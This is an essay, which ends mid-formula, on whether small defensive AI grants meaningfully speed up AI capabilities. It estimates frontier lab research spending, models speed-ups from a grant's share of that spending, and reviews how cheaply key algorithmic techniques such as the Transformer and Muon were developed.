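# Do small defensive AI projects advance AI capabilities when frontier labs spend billions?

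## The argument from small budgets

Defensive AI projects use artificial intelligence to protect people and systems from harm, or try to make AI itself safer. Most have far smaller budgets than the companies that train the most capable models, and their funders often ask whether the work also advances the capabilities it is meant to guard against. Suppose a charitable foundation is considering a $1 million grant for a tool that finds and repairs flaws in widely used software so that criminals and hostile states can't exploit them. A program that can find these flaws may also be able to use them to break in, and the techniques behind it might make AI systems better programmers in general. A common reply to this concern is that $1 million cannot matter when the leading companies spend billions.

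In a close real-world parallel, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, awarded seven small companies $1 million each to build systems that find and fix software flaws automatically, as part of a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA, 2024). According to *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the seven finalists' systems all scanned a large body of code for hidden flaws, checked that a hacker could really use the ones they found, and then wrote patches. The checking step overlaps with attack, since a system that can show a flaw is usable has already done part of the work of using it.

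DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the August 2025 final found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost per task was about $152. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their language models, so the systems drew on general ability that those companies had already paid to create.

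Experts take the foundation's worry seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, gives flaw-finding tools as an example of defensive work that may also speed up attackers. It says that investors and researchers, as well as governments, have a duty to weigh the benefit to defenders against the help to attackers.

### Differential technological development and the basic terms

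The case for funding such a tool rests on differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) compares this to promoting low-emission technologies to limit climate change, where the relative timing of inventions affects how much harm society suffers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described the concept in his book *Superintelligence*, as the researchers note in their announcement of the paper. It has since spread well beyond philosophy, and the essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* finds related ideas in the "defensive acceleration" agenda of Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in the writing of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and in OpenAI's biodefence programme.

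Relative pace is what matters in all of these. A project that brings both a defence and the matching attack forward by six months leaves the balance about where it was. The order of arrival matters for the same reason. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues that even a small boost could be valuable if it brings a protective capability into use before the danger it protects against. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that if AI systems take over AI research, offensive capabilities might arrive before the defences people need against them.

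A *defensive project* is work whose funders want it to protect people or systems against harm from AI or another dangerous technology. Examples include the flaw-repair tool, software that screens orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, and research into whether a model deceives the people who oversee it. This definition is broader than the glossary entry for defensive technologies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers only technologies that reduce another technology's risks "without modifying that technology". Much safety research does modify the technology, because its purpose is to change how AI models behave.

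The *frontier labs* are the companies that train the most capable general models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *General capability* is how well a model performs across many tasks, such as reasoning, coding and planning. *Offensive capability* is the ability to cause a specific harm, and it can rise while general capability stays the same. For example, someone who connects an existing model to a program that tests whether a software flaw will let an intruder in may get a system that is better at breaking into computers, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

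The *marginal contribution* of a project is the difference it makes given what others are already doing. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the project. In the DARPA final, the software's maintainers discovered and patched one of the 18 real flaws in parallel with the competitors. They would have fixed it anyway, so the competing system's marginal contribution to fixing it was close to nothing. We can only guess at the counterfactual for the other 17 flaws. Somebody else might have found them a month or ten years later, and that person might have been an attacker.

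A *speed-up* is how much earlier a given level of capability arrives with a project than it would have without it. If models would have reached a certain score on a programming test on 30 June, and a project brings the date forward to 29 June, the speed-up is one day. This measure suits the foundation's question because other people would eventually discover most useful techniques, so a single project usually changes only when capabilities arrive.

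### The five premises

People tend to make the argument from small budgets in a sentence or two. Its conclusion is that a funder may ignore the effect of a small defensive grant on AI capabilities, and to reach that conclusion it needs five premises:

1. Capability progress comes roughly in proportion to research spending.
2. A defensive grant is a tiny share of that spending.
3. A defensive dollar yields no more capability than a frontier lab's average dollar.
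4. The effect of the grant on capability stops at the project's own work.
5. A funder may disregard an effect this small.

Given premises 1 and 2, we can estimate a project's contribution to AI progress from its share of spending, which is easier than assessing the research itself. If a year of spending produces a year of progress, then a thousandth of that spending produces about a thousandth of the progress, or roughly nine hours' worth. The foundation's $1 million grant is a much smaller share than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024 alone.

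The calculation would fail if defensive money were unusually effective at raising capability, but premise 3 rules that out. The premise seems generous to the other side at first. A lab pays people who are trying to raise capability, while the foundation would mostly pay people who are trying to patch software, so one would expect the foundation's money to raise capability less per dollar. However, the premise is about the expected yield of defensive work, and it could hold for most grants while a few exceptions raised capability a great deal.

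The grant pays for some salaries and computing time, and Premise 4 counts only the capability in the work the project's staff produce before the project ends. If other people copy the project, build on it or race to beat it, the argument leaves out whatever they do.

Premise 5 is a value judgement, while the other four are factual claims. Whether a funder can disregard a delay as short as nine hours depends on how bad it is for dangerous AI to arrive that much sooner, and on what the grant achieves. Someone who thinks small differences in timing can decide whether a defence arrives before an attack has a reason to hesitate. Some safety researchers prefer a stricter standard, under which safety work should minimise its side effects on capabilities.

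The argument also works better for general capability than for offensive capability. A small grant matters little beside a lab's billions when both could advance general capability. Lab spending also adds to offensive capability, since a model that codes better will usually be better at finding flaws. But for a specific harm, it is more useful to compare the grant with what others spend on that particular ability, and in a neglected area of security or biology $1 million might be a large part of the total. A funder who is satisfied that the flaw-repair tool will not speed up the next generation of models has therefore answered only part of the question about danger.

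### Who makes the argument, and in what form

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, a method that trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly), made a version of this argument in 2023. He expects the capability progress that safety research incidentally produces to be a small part of the total, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they are not trying to accelerate it, and returns diminish when many people work in it at once.

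Christiano's version counts people instead of dollars, and it is in some ways stronger than the argument above. If safety researchers aim at something other than capability, their work should on average advance it less than a lab's work does, which is more than premise 3 requires. Diminishing returns also support his version. When a thousand people already work on a problem, one more adds less than a thousandth of what they achieve together, so the strict proportionality in premise 1 would overstate a newcomer's contribution. Christiano presents this as a default expectation that the details of a particular case can overturn. He was defending his own past work at the time, and his critics think RLHF was an exception.

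Some funders reason similarly about their own grants. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety research, has defended the fund with the guess that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as effectively as research that affects it by accident. If that is roughly right, premise 3 easily holds for a typical grant, but the figure is one person's estimate and isn't based on measurement. Another manager of the fund is more cautious, and thinks the most obvious way its grants could do net harm is by advancing capabilities more than safety.

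Forethought's version of the argument depends on what a project does, and very little on its budget. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, separate applications that are peripheral to core AI progress from those that might have a real effect on timelines (when transformative AI arrives). A tool for automated negotiation, their example of a peripheral application, could shorten timelines only by adding to general excitement and so attracting investment, and could lengthen them by drawing talented people away from other areas of AI. They think the net effect on timelines is likely to be very small, and that a well-chosen application of this kind will almost certainly have larger effects elsewhere.

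Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make no such claim for applications closer to the core. Automating research in one field, for instance, might spill over into automating it in others. For these applications, they would have the funder compare the expected benefit of having the application earlier with the expected benefit of the longer AI timelines that would come from not building it, because the world might use the extra time to prepare. They expect that in some circumstances the benefits of building will be greater, even for a person who strongly dislikes faster timelines. But the funder still has to make the comparison, even when the project's budget is small.

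The foundation's flaw-repair tool is hard to place in either of these two groups. It looks peripheral if it is a program that connects an existing model to testing software and a database of known flaws. It would look less peripheral if the same $1 million paid for a new way of training models to understand large bodies of code, because frontier labs do much of their research by writing code, and a better coding model could speed up work on its successor.

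A grant of almost exactly this size has already caused a dispute of this kind. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, recommended $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark (a standard test) of how well AI agents perform software engineering tasks. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a critical forum post, includes the objection that the professor in charge was also developing agents. Max Nadeau, speaking for the funder when it invited proposals, had expected most of the effort to go into measuring performance and little into raising it. This defence relies on the aim of the work, much like the reasoning behind premise 3, and would be equally strong or weak for a grant ten times the size.

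The funder did not rely on the effect being negligible either. Before launching the programme, its leader, Ajeya Cotra, surveyed 47 people experienced in AI risk. She told them that she expected the work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI but thought the benefits were greater. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023) reports that of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. The main question was whether the programme would be good or bad on the whole, so the answers are evidence that informed people accepted the trade-off, but not that the acceleration would be small.

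One respondent, Oliver Habryka, did consider the size of the budget. He was more confident than not that slowing AI down is good, and he thought that smaller fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) costing less than about $1 million were probably worth funding, while a $5 million run to train frontier language models on a large variety of game environments seemed bad. The larger run also differs in kind, because it aims directly at making models act more capably on their own. It is therefore hard to tell how much he would still object if the same run cost $500,000.

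Premise 2 is difficult to dispute for a grant of $1 million, and the main objections are to premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 is that a defensive dollar yields no more capability than a lab's, and the objection is that a cheap idea can be worth far more than it cost. Premise 4 is that a project's effect stops at its own work. One objection to it is that when a project releases its work openly, people may use it on a scale far beyond the project's budget. Another is that a small project can change what the large labs work on, in which case its effect would extend to work funded by the labs' billions.

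## What a grant's share of spending implies

To estimate a speed-up from premises 1 and 2, a funder divides the grant by what the frontier labs spend, so the result depends on which spending is counted. Published figures for annual "AI spending" range from about $20 billion to more than $700 billion, and the larger ones include a lot besides research.

### The formula

Let R be the amount that frontier labs spend on research in a year, and suppose that the rate of progress varies as R^λ, meaning R to the power λ (lambda). A project that adds d dollars a year raises the rate from R^λ to (R + d)^λ. When d is tiny compared with R, that is an increase of about λ × d/R as a fraction of the original rate. If the project runs for a time T, the field ends up ahead by the progress it would otherwise have made in a period of

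speed-up ≈ λ × (d/R) × T

Only the grant's total matters here, so $1 million spent in one year gives the same answer as $500,000 a year for two years, as long as R stays the same.

The exponent λ measures diminishing returns to simultaneous effort. Doubling the spending doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Returns diminish because some teams unknowingly run the same experiments and because labs hire their most promising candidates first. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Charles Jones put the exponent into a model of economic growth in 1995 and allowed it any value above 0 and up to 1. In his 2023 model of the transition to very capable AI, Tom Davidson's best guess was 0.7, at which doubling the spending raises the pace by 62%.

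These values are closer to informed assumptions than to measurements. In historical data, a low λ is hard to distinguish from discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, because both make spending rise faster than progress. The argument doesn't need a precise value, though.

As an illustration, if R is $50 billion a year and λ is 1, the foundation's $1 million is one part in 50,000 of a year's research spending and advances AI capabilities by about 10 minutes. With λ at 0.5, the advance is about 5 minutes. Even if researchers helped each other so much that λ were 2, it would be only about 21 minutes. A $100 million portfolio would advance capabilities by about 17.5 hours with λ at 1.

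By the same arithmetic, the $1 million project would need to yield about 140 times as much capability per dollar as the lab's average dollar to bring capabilities forward by a full day. This multiple doesn't depend on λ, because λ describes only how much less an extra dollar yields than the average one.

### Four measures of frontier spending

The most quoted figures are for capital spending on data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the trend continues, they will spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, a $1 million grant equals 41 seconds of their capital spending.

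Capital spending is the wrong figure to compare a grant with. It pays for buildings and chips that stay in use for years, so a year's purchases don't correspond to a year's research. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and then only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Most of the capacity also goes to customers other than the frontier labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The labs also use a large part of their own computing power to answer customers' questions.

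Long-term contracts are misleading in a similar way. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, but only $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends through 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

A lab's total costs are a better measure, and Anthropic's are now public. The company filed its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October 2026 and added third-quarter accounts a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, so the company's costs were about $17.5 billion. Its costs for the whole first half of the year were about $17.0 billion. At the third-quarter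 pace, they would be about $70 billion a year, though the quarter included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

OpenAI has no public prospectus, so its figures come from leaks and press reports. It spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which drew on audited accounts that the Financial Times also checked. For 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in, and *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Tom's Hardware) reports projected revenue of $36 billion. Together these figures suggest that OpenAI will spend about $80 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total.

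Total costs still include serving customers, paying commissions to the cloud companies that resell the models, and marketing. A funder worried about capability progress needs the research and development costs alone, which are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. The same figures also give an upper limit. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had 66% of its revenue left, or about $10.8 billion, and it still made an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so research and general administration together must have cost about $11.5 billion. Research alone therefore cost between $5.9 billion and $11.5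 billion in six months, or roughly $12 billion to $23 billion a year.

Anthropic's computing bill rose to $9.86 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm. That was more than it spent in the previous two quarters combined. If two-thirds still went on research and internal use, Anthropic was spending about $26 billion a year on them. The true figure may be lower, because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing at short notice and high prices, which it tends to do when customers want more than it can supply.

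Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users. The same split in 2026 would put $25 billion into research, and adding Anthropic's $26 billion would bring the total for the two companies to about $51 billion a year. The illustrative R of $50 billion is therefore close to this sourced estimate, and the foundation's $1 million still buys about 10 minutes of research at that rate.

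That estimate leaves out research salaries and other labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for just under half of the computing used by five developers at the end of 2025. The other three were Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. If those three spend on research in the same proportion to their computing use, the five together spend a little over $100 billion a year, and the grant buys 5 minutes. But labs keep many of their findings secret and repeat one another's work, so adding up their budgets overstates the effort behind each new discovery. Measured against OpenAI's $25 billion alone, the grant buys 21 minutes.

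The narrowest measure is what labs spend on computing power for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. They found that final runs also took a small share at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%).

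This is arguably the fairest comparison for a small project, which could not pay for a final training run but might contribute to the search for techniques. It changes the answer very little. If 90% of the two American labs' research computing is exploration of this kind, R falls from about $50 billion to about $45 billion.

| What the grant is compared with | Amount per year | What $1 million buys if λ is 1 |
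|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies, 2026 | $770 billion | 41 seconds |
| Anthropic's total costs, at the third-quarter pace | $70 billion | 7.5 minutes |
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | about $50 billion | 10 minutes |
| The part of that research computing spent on exploration | about $45 billion | 12 minutes |

Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If that continues, $1 million two years from now will be about a sixteenth as large a share of Anthropic's computing spending as it is today, and about a ninth as large a share of OpenAI's. In 2024, when OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing, $1 million would have bought nearly two hours of the company's progress.

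Premise 1 could be badly wrong over several years and still be accurate enough for a grant, because the formula estimates only the effect of a very small addition at a given moment, with everyone's existing knowledge held fixed. OpenAI's research computing, for example, has risen about fivefold in two years. If its progress is less than five times as fast as in 2024, capability has not kept pace with spending over that period, whether because λ is low or because the remaining problems are harder.

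### How large defensive funding has become

Many defensive grants are about as small as assumed in the argument. Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) grant for the Princeton benchmark comes to 11 minutes with R at $50 billion and λ at 1. Whole programmes are larger; for example, in early 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, which comes to 7 hours if all of it counts as capability research.

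The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers and individual grants of up to £1 million. Contributions from companies and other funders helped bring the total to £27 million (about $36 million) by February 2026, equal to roughly 6 hours of frontier AI spending. ARIA, the UK government's agency for high-risk research, funds Safeguarded AI, which aims to give mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. It set aside £59 million (about $78 million) for the programme, equal to about 14 hours of that spending.

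In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, which includes protection against the risks of AI. It gave no timetable and did not say how it would divide the money. If $1 billion went to resilience in a single year, the formula would give a speed-up of about a week. If the entire $25 billion went to AI research in one year, that would be half of R, and the approximation behind the formula would no longer hold. A funder on this scale can't rely on premise 2 and would have to argue from the content of the work it funds.

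A foundation that makes many small grants faces a similar problem. If it approves each one because 10 minutes is negligible, it may approve a hundred without considering that they add up to 17.5 hours. That total is an overestimate if most of the work does little for capability, but the foundation can only know that by looking at the projects.

### People, ideas and computing power

The 10-minute estimate assumes that the project has the same effect as giving the lab a little more money to spend in its usual way. It therefore treats a defensive dollar as being as productive as the lab's average dollar and leaves out what other people do with the work, as premises 3 and 4 allow. It also assumes that money is the input that limits progress, and this assumption affects the answer far more than the choice of λ does.

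Suppose the labs are short of skilled people. At $200,000 each, $1 million employs five researchers for a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic about 5,300 employees, so the five would be roughly a thousandth of its workforce. At average productivity, they would bring capabilities forward by roughly a thousandth of a year, or more than 8 hours, which is nearly 50 times the estimate from money. To bring capabilities forward by a day, the team would need to be only about three times as productive as the average Anthropic employee. That is much less demanding than 140 times, and an exceptional team might manage it.

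Counting people, as Christiano does, therefore gives small projects a larger effect than counting dollars. The figure of 8 hours should be lower, though, because other labs also employ researchers, a defensive team spends most of its time on something other than capabilities, and the five researchers would have very little computing power. Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing works out to about $7.4 million a year per employee, including computing used to serve customers. The whole grant would pay for about seven weeks of one employee's share.

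If people and computing power both matter, the speed-up is roughly a weighted sum of the project's share of each. With weights of 0.5 each, a grant spent entirely on salaries speeds up progress by about 4 hours, since it adds almost no computing power.

Some evidence suggests that computing power is the scarcer input. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more of it than the company has, Tom's Hardware reports. Its computing costs in the first nine months of 2026 were 329% higher than a year earlier, while its headcount grew by about 170% over the year to September. OpenAI projects spending $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and $262 billion on everything else. But customer demand explains part of this spending, and a shortage of capacity for customers doesn't prove that research is also short of capacity.

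A lab can also trade one input for another. If researchers contributed more per dollar than chips, it could raise salaries and buy fewer chips until the two contributed about equally. If labs do this, money is a fair common measure, and 10 minutes is a better estimate than 8 hours. But this reasoning fails for people the labs can't hire. Some safety researchers would refuse to work on capabilities at any salary, so if one of them makes a discovery that helps a lab, the lab gains something it could not have bought.

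AI systems may be making human researchers less scarce. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Rijo reports that the company also warned investors it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If computing power can do more and more of researchers' work, five extra people add less than their share of the headcount suggests.

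Faster progress could also shrink a 10-minute lead. If the project contributes a fixed improvement and the pace of research later doubles for other reasons, the labs could make the same improvement in 5 minutes. But the lead can last if the improvement helps researchers make the next one, because each later step also arrives 10 minutes early.

Ideas are harder to price than people or chips. Denain and Wu note that if most research computing goes to finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Companies behind the frontier should therefore be able to skip many experiments and put a larger share of their research computing into final training runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's figure, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if the training total excludes its video models.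 Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

Even if ideas are scarce, most of the money spent on exploration goes to testing them. If a small project suggests a promising but untested technique, the lab still has to pay for experiments to learn whether it works in a large model. If the project also shows convincingly that the technique works, it could save the lab far more than the project cost.

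## New techniques developed on small budgets

If the foundation's $1 million paid for a technique that every frontier lab used to train its models, the effect could be much larger than the 10 minutes estimated from the grant's share of spending. Premise 3 therefore depends on how often small projects find useful techniques and how much those techniques are worth to a lab.

Researchers measure a technique's value by its *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more computing power a developer would need to get the same result without it. Suppose a lab's usual method takes 3 million chip-hours to train a model to a certain standard, and a new method takes 2 million. The new method's gain is 1.5. The lab could cut its computing bill by a third, but it is more likely to use all 3 million chip-hours and get a model as good as the old method would produce with 4.5 million. Epoch AI's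 *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this larger figure, the actual computing power multiplied by the gain, "effective compute".

### What it costs to develop a technique

Many of the techniques in current language models took very little computing power to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and noted the capacity of the hardware.

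Researchers limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could have developed about half of the 36 innovations. Researchers limited to eight H100s, a standard AI chip, could also have developed about half. Nine of the innovations needed negligible computation. Most of these nine were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to show that the results were unchanged.

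The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, was among the cheapest of the 36 innovations in the catalogue. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its rated speed, repeating the paper's experiments would now cost less than $100. On the same assumptions, the experiments for the most expensive innovation, a way of training models to predict several words at once, would cost about $800,000. A $1 million grant spent entirely on computing could have paid for the published experiments behind any one of the 36, though a few needed hundreds of chips at once.

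Barnett's figures cover only the cost of the published experiments. They leave out salaries, unpublished failed attempts and early exploration, and later work to confirm that a technique holds up in much larger models, which often takes more computation than the discovery did. Because Barnett started from techniques already in use, his catalogue also omits ideas that cost as much and failed. A funder can use it to estimate what a success costs, but not how likely a new project is to succeed.

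Companies also produced most of the innovations, with Barnett labeling 29 as industrial and 7 as academic. The Transformer's inventors worked at Google, so its success came from a large lab's own spending and doesn't show that small outside projects do better. Seven out of 36 is still a respectable share if academic researchers had much less than a fifth of the money, as they probably did. But the catalogue can't include methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret, and it counts every innovation equally, regardless of its value.

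Cheap discoveries may be getting rarer. Among the innovations that needed a measurable amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing power per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so the experiments are becoming more expensive. Barnett calculates that if the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 arithmetic operations, which would cost about $2 million at the prices assumed above. Part of the rise may be only because researchers who have more chips tend to use them, and Barnett expects that they could manage with less if they had to. His figures don't cover post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training has generally taken less computing power than pretraining, so small projects may have a better chance there.

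### How much one technique is worth

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The requirement therefore fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year, and by about 22,000 over the whole period. The estimate comes from a formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of text it learned from, and lets the same size and amount of text count for more each year. This method gives the total improvement but doesn't identify the techniques responsible.

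In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from individual techniques in a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and compared how much computing power each version needed to reach the same error. Most single changes reduced the computing power needed by a factor of less than 2. A newer formula for the signals that artificial neurons pass on reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of representing word order by 1.44. Moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range gave one of the largest gains, a factor of 1.87. Different schedules for slowing down the learning process made a difference of under 5%.

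The gains also overlapped. The individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM (long short-term memory network, an older design that processes text one word at a time), multiply to 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared an LSTM directly with a model that had all the improvements, the gain was only 7.9. For four changes made since the first Transformer, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. They suspect that the parts of a modern system suit one another, so an old part put back into one performs worse than it did in its original system. A small project that tests its technique in isolation may therefore overestimate what the technique will add to a lab's system.

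Two changes produced far larger gains than the rest, and both gains grew with the size of training runs. One was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The other was a new rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues had favoured larger models, but the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 computing budgets, the move to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain and the new rule a 3.7-fold gain, out of a total gain of 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where these two make up 88% of the total.

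These estimates are extrapolations from very small models to budgets at least ten thousand times larger. When the researchers varied the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25% in either direction, while still matching their small-scale measurements, the estimated total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The same two changes still accounted for most of it. So the finding that a few techniques matter much more than the others is more reliable than the size of any one gain.

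Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data, which may matter more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each combination of published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 over the period, and better model design gave 3.7. Design improved by a factor of 1.24 a year, so a project that found a gain of 1.1 would have matched more than two-fifths of a year's published progress in design. That comparison applies only to small models, and Patel and Han think much of the value of research on model design is that it makes very large training runs possible.

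### Why the largest labs gain most

A technique that was cheap to discover can still bring most of its benefit to the companies with the most computing power, partly because the savings are proportional to what a company spends. Doubling training efficiency saves $500 on a $1,000 training run and $500 million on a $1 billion run.

The gain from the two most valuable techniques also grew with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. The part of a model's error that training can remove shrank in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer, where C is computing power. If we set the two errors equal, the Transformer's gain grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is now the LSTM's computing power. Each tenfold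 increase in C therefore nearly doubles the gain.

The Transformer was developed on eight chips, but most of its eventual value came from training runs that its inventors could not have afforded. By Barnett's count, the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took about 2,600 times as much computation as the Transformer's, because the researchers had to train models of many sizes to see how the best balance between model size and training data changed as computation increased.

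Small experiments can also overstate how much a technique will help at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper claiming that filtering out poor training text helps small models, but that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". So the foundation can't take a promising result on a small model as evidence of an equal gain at the frontier. The frontier gain will probably be smaller in most cases, though in a few it may be many times larger.

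### Cheap techniques that labs did and did not adopt

RMSNorm is a fairly typical success. Two academic researchers published it in 2019 as a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Their experiments would cost about $300 today on the earlier assumptions. Meta used the technique in Llama 3. Gundlach and colleagues measured a compute-equivalent gain of 1.09 over the method it replaced. They also point out that it makes training more stable, which this measure doesn't capture.

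Muon is more recent and more valuable. It is an optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training examples, and it came out of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each run took 45 minutes at most, so trying out ideas was cheap. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimizer improved one of the contest's speed records by a factor of 1.35. They also report using it to match the largest version of GPT-2 with $175 of computing, a figure that covers one training run but not the research.

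Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has used Muon in large-scale training. Its researchers reported a roughly twofold gain over AdamW, the previous standard optimizer, according to lucaslingle's blog post *AdamW or Muon?*, which also tests the two. Moonshot adapted Muon to large models, and PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, now offers both the original version and Moonshot's. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), a paper from the company Essential AI, also reports a better trade-off between computing power and training time than with AdamW, especially when the model processes many examples at once. Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025) described Muon as starting to displace AdamW.

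AdamW dates from 2017, and both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 still used it in 2024. Its adoption doesn't prove that it brought a large gain, since Gundlach and colleagues found a negligible difference between AdamW and its predecessor, Adam.

The large labs did not adopt the Mogrifier LSTM, a refinement of the LSTM that its inventors tested on small language models. Neither Llama 3 nor DeepSeek-V3 uses it, because both are Transformers, and improvements to the LSTM are of little use to labs that have abandoned that design. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that many other LSTM variants improved little on the original.

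The training contest that produced Muon also shows how small most improvements are. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that together lowered the record time, each saving between half a second and 4 seconds. In another version of the contest, where competitors may change little besides the optimizer, the company Prime Intellect let AI agents search for improvements for two weeks. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips for about 10,000 runs and cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930. At $3 an hour, the chips would cost about $42,000. The 2% improvement was in one small model and may not carry over to a large one.

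### The expected value of a rare success

To convert a gain into a speed-up, we need to know how fast effective compute is growing anyway. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grows 4.1 times a year. Better methods contribute a factor of about 3 on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, so effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. A technique with a gain of g then brings capabilities forward by

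speed-up = (ln g / ln 12) × 1 year

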